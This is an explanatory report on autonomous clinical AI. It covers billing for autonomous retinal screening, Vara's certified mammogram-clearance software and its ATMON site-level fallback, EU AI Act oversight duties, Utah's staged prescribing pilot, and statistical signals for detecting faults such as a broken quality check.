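The American billing code for autonomous retinal screening, CPT 92229, describes photographs with automated analysis and a report. A message about image quality is a weak basis for billing the code, because under the American Medical Association's guidance, autonomous software must reach a clinically meaningful conclusion. Insurers' payments are not determined by that guidance, so a clinic should ask each insurer about such claims before it starts the service.

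Quality measures raise the same problem. HEDIS, the set of measures that most American health plans report, counts a diabetic eye examination when an eye-care professional, a reading centre or an AI system has interpreted the photographs. Under that wording, ungradable photographs should not count, but the examination that follows them would.

If a practice receives $40 for each patient with a result and nothing for the rest, 100 patients bring in $2,540 at Stanford's success rate of 63.5% and $3,844 at the IDx-DR trial's 96.1%. The difference gives the practice a good reason to buy dilating drops and train its staff, but an equally good reason to choose software that grades photographs it should reject. Paying for every attempt would remove the reason to choose such software, but it would also weaken the incentive to buy drops and train staff. An insurer could instead pay for a failed examination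 only when the practice shows that the patient reached the fallback path.

### Vara's certificate and its return to human reading

In September 2026 the German company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara (2026) says the software is the first breast product anywhere with such approval. The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must read every exam the software does not clear.

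Vara gives much of the credit to a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the clearance threshold for each site and monitors changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system and daily performance. A longer account by Vara adds cancer detection and recall rates. When these signals leave defined limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading. This site-level fallback addresses a problem that no rule for single cases can solve, because software that has begun to make confident errors will not flag those cases as uncertain.

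Neither document gives the limits or explains how long a signal must stay outside them, how quickly the site switches over, who decides to restore autonomous clearance, or what happens to women whom the software cleared shortly before the alarm. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that Vara has not named the body that assessed it, and that its main study, PRAIM, tested AI-supported reading rather than clearance without a radiologist's reading.

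The limits matter because some signals show a fault much sooner than others. At PRAIM's rates, a site that screens 100 women a day, or 25,000 a year, would find about 155 cancers a year, including two or three in exams the software tagged as normal. If a fault tripled the number of cancers in those exams to seven or eight, the yearly count of cancers found would fall by about five. Chance alone moves that count by more than 12 in roughly one year in three, so the site could not detect the fault from its cancer detection rate.

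The share of exams cleared responds much faster. If the software normally clears 57 of 100 exams a day, the number will usually vary between 47 and 67 by chance, so staff could spot a jump to 75 the same day. But a site that returned to human reading whenever the number left that range would do so on eight or nine of its 250 screening days a year even if nothing was wrong. Widening the range to 42–72 would cut false alarms to less than one a year, but a drift from 57 to 62 exams a day would then typically take about two months to set off the alarm. A buyer needs to know how wide a range Vara chose.

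The switch also depends on having enough radiologists. A site needs 86 readings a day if two radiologists read each of the 43 exams that the software does not clear, and 200 if they read every exam. A site that has cut its reading staff by half would have to find radiologists at short notice. Vara compares its software to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots, but those pilots are already in the cockpit. The site's contract with the screening programme should therefore say who will read the extra exams and within how many days.

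### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Vara says that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the European Union's AI Act will require. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override outputs and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to trust automated output too readily.

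The article does not require a person to check each diagnosis, so it allows autonomous clearance. A service could satisfy much of it by having trained staff monitor the signals, with the ability to switch the software off. It is less clear whether an automatic switch counts as human oversight. ATMON may well react faster than a person, but the article is about what people can do, so somebody must at least receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it.

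These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but The Next Web reports that the date is now 2 August 2028. MedTech Dive writes that ATMON helped Vara meet the Act's requirement, although the requirement is not yet in force for such products.

### Utah's staged release from review

A pilot in Utah reduces physician review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes software from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The software's effective autonomy is therefore zero for the first 100 patients and rises sharply with the 101st, although the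 software stays the same.

By the rule of three, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without one, and 0.6% after 500. That may be good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and the patient would notice a rash. The same schedule wouldn't work for breast screening, because only about three of 500 women screened would have cancer, and a woman whose cancer the software missed would notice nothing for months. A diagnostic service that wants to loosen review in stages should base each stage on the number of patients with disease rather than the total number of patients.

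Utah is also drafting a law on such arrangements. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft of 24 November, which defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample of outputs or checking them afterwards would not count, so the acne pilot would have no meaningful review after its 100th patient. Review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time would not count either. A hospital's supervised system could therefore legally become autonomous if its reader were overloaded, and Utah would allow an autonomous system only under a special agreement with the state.

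The draft would also make hospitals answer six questions in writing for every AI tool, including which patients they use it on, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who is told when it fails. A good routing policy would already answer most of them. Under the draft, anyone who can configure or disable a system that acts before review could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider. A company whose system lets it switch off a site's autonomy remotely, as Vara's does, would probably fit that description. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that in October the American Medical Association published its own framework for dividing responsibility.

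### Permissions tied to evidence

Liu and Liu, whose scale of autonomy classifies each task separately, propose two documents that could together contain a routing policy. An *automation scope of practice* records what the software may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a surgeon may perform. An *autonomy safety case* sets out the evidence that the software can do this safely in that service, and the remaining risks. If a condition is not met, they would have the service withhold the action, lower its level of autonomy or suspend it.

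For the retinal practice, one entry in the scope of practice might allow the software to report a normal result for an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, if the photograph was taken with the approved camera and the morning test succeeded. The safety case would cite the manufacturer's trial, the practice's own rate of ungradable photographs and an audit of cleared patients. It would also state the highest miss rate compatible with that audit. If the morning test failed, the software could still suggest results, but the remote grader would have to confirm each one.

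*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how to decide what belongs in the scope of practice. A hospital divides its workflow into small tasks and assigns each a tier based on clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. It then checks whether severe or irreversible harm, uncertainty or unfairness calls for closer review, and names who may act and who must supervise. The strictest tier covers tasks that a hospital may not delegate, such as high-stakes diagnosis where errors are hard to verify or could do irreversible harm. Taken literally, this tier could rule out letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them, which European regulators now permit. Neither paper reports a trial of its documents, so a hospital that adopts them should expect to adjust them.

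### Signals to track

Manufacturers increasingly supply monitoring with their products. Lunit, another maker of mammography software, introduced a tool in November that shows each site how its AI is performing (Imaging Technology News, *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs*, 2026). But a manufacturer's tool may not record whether a patient kept her appointment, so the clinic has to collect some of the following data itself.

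| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Patients without a result, by cause, site and camera | Dirty lens, new operator, older patients or a software update |
| Success of each retake | Low success suggests cataracts, so stop sooner |
| Patients with no outcome after the deadline | Failed runs or lost handovers |
| Completed referrals after a positive result and after none | Patients misunderstand the message or cannot attend |
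| Share of patients the software clears each day | A shifted threshold or a failed quality check |
| Disease found in an audit of cleared patients | More missed disease |

The overall rate of ungradable photographs can hide a broken camera. Suppose ten cameras each photograph 100 patients a month, and 5% of the photographs are ungradable. If one camera's rate rises to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 8.5%, which a manager might mistake for normal variation. A small number of failures can also make a working camera look broken. When the makers of IDx-DR repeated the test ten times on each of 24 people, five of the 240 sets of photographs failed, and all five came from the same person. A manager who saw those failures on one camera's record might have sent the camera for repair.

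The audit is the only signal in the table that measures missed disease directly, but it needs a large sample. In the invented screening clinic, 1.2% of the patients cleared by the software had disease. An audit of 300 of them would find about 4 cases, or 7 if the miss rate doubled, and chance could easily explain the difference. An audit of 1,000 would find about 12 cases, or 24 if the rate doubled, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. These figures hold only if the sample is random. A clinic can also audit the accepted photographs with the lowest quality scores, where errors are probably more common, but it should report those results separately.

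### When fewer withheld results are bad news

The abstention or ungradable rate can fall because photographs have improved or because a quality check has stopped working. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have disease, and the number with ungradable photographs drops from 200 to 80. As before, the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on good photographs. In the last column, an update has made the software accept unreadable photographs from 120 patients and classify them all as normal.

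| | Before | Better photographs | Broken quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Patients cleared by the software | 656 | 754 | 776 |
| Positive results, as a share of all results | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| Diseased patients cleared | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| Unreadable photographs in an audit of 100 accepted patients | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Stored bad photographs that the software rejects, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

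Effective autonomy for clearance rises in both cases, and rises more when the check is broken. The share of positive results falls slightly, but a two-point difference in one month could be chance. Retakes would become rarer in both cases, so a drop in retakes would not show which explanation is right either.

The clinic can keep 100 photographs that several readers agree are ungradable and run them through the software after every update. The photographs stay the same, so any change in the number rejected must come from the software or its settings. The check takes a few minutes and needs no new patients. It would miss a fault that affects only new photographs, such as a different image format from a replacement camera, so a grader should also look at a sample of recently accepted photographs.

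An alarm that sounds only when too many patients lack a result would not sound during the broken month, so the policy needs a lower limit on the share of patients without a result as well as an upper one. If the share falls below the lower limit, a grader should check the photographs of cleared patients until the clinic knows the cause, and the clinic should recall anyone whose photographs were too poor to support a normal result.
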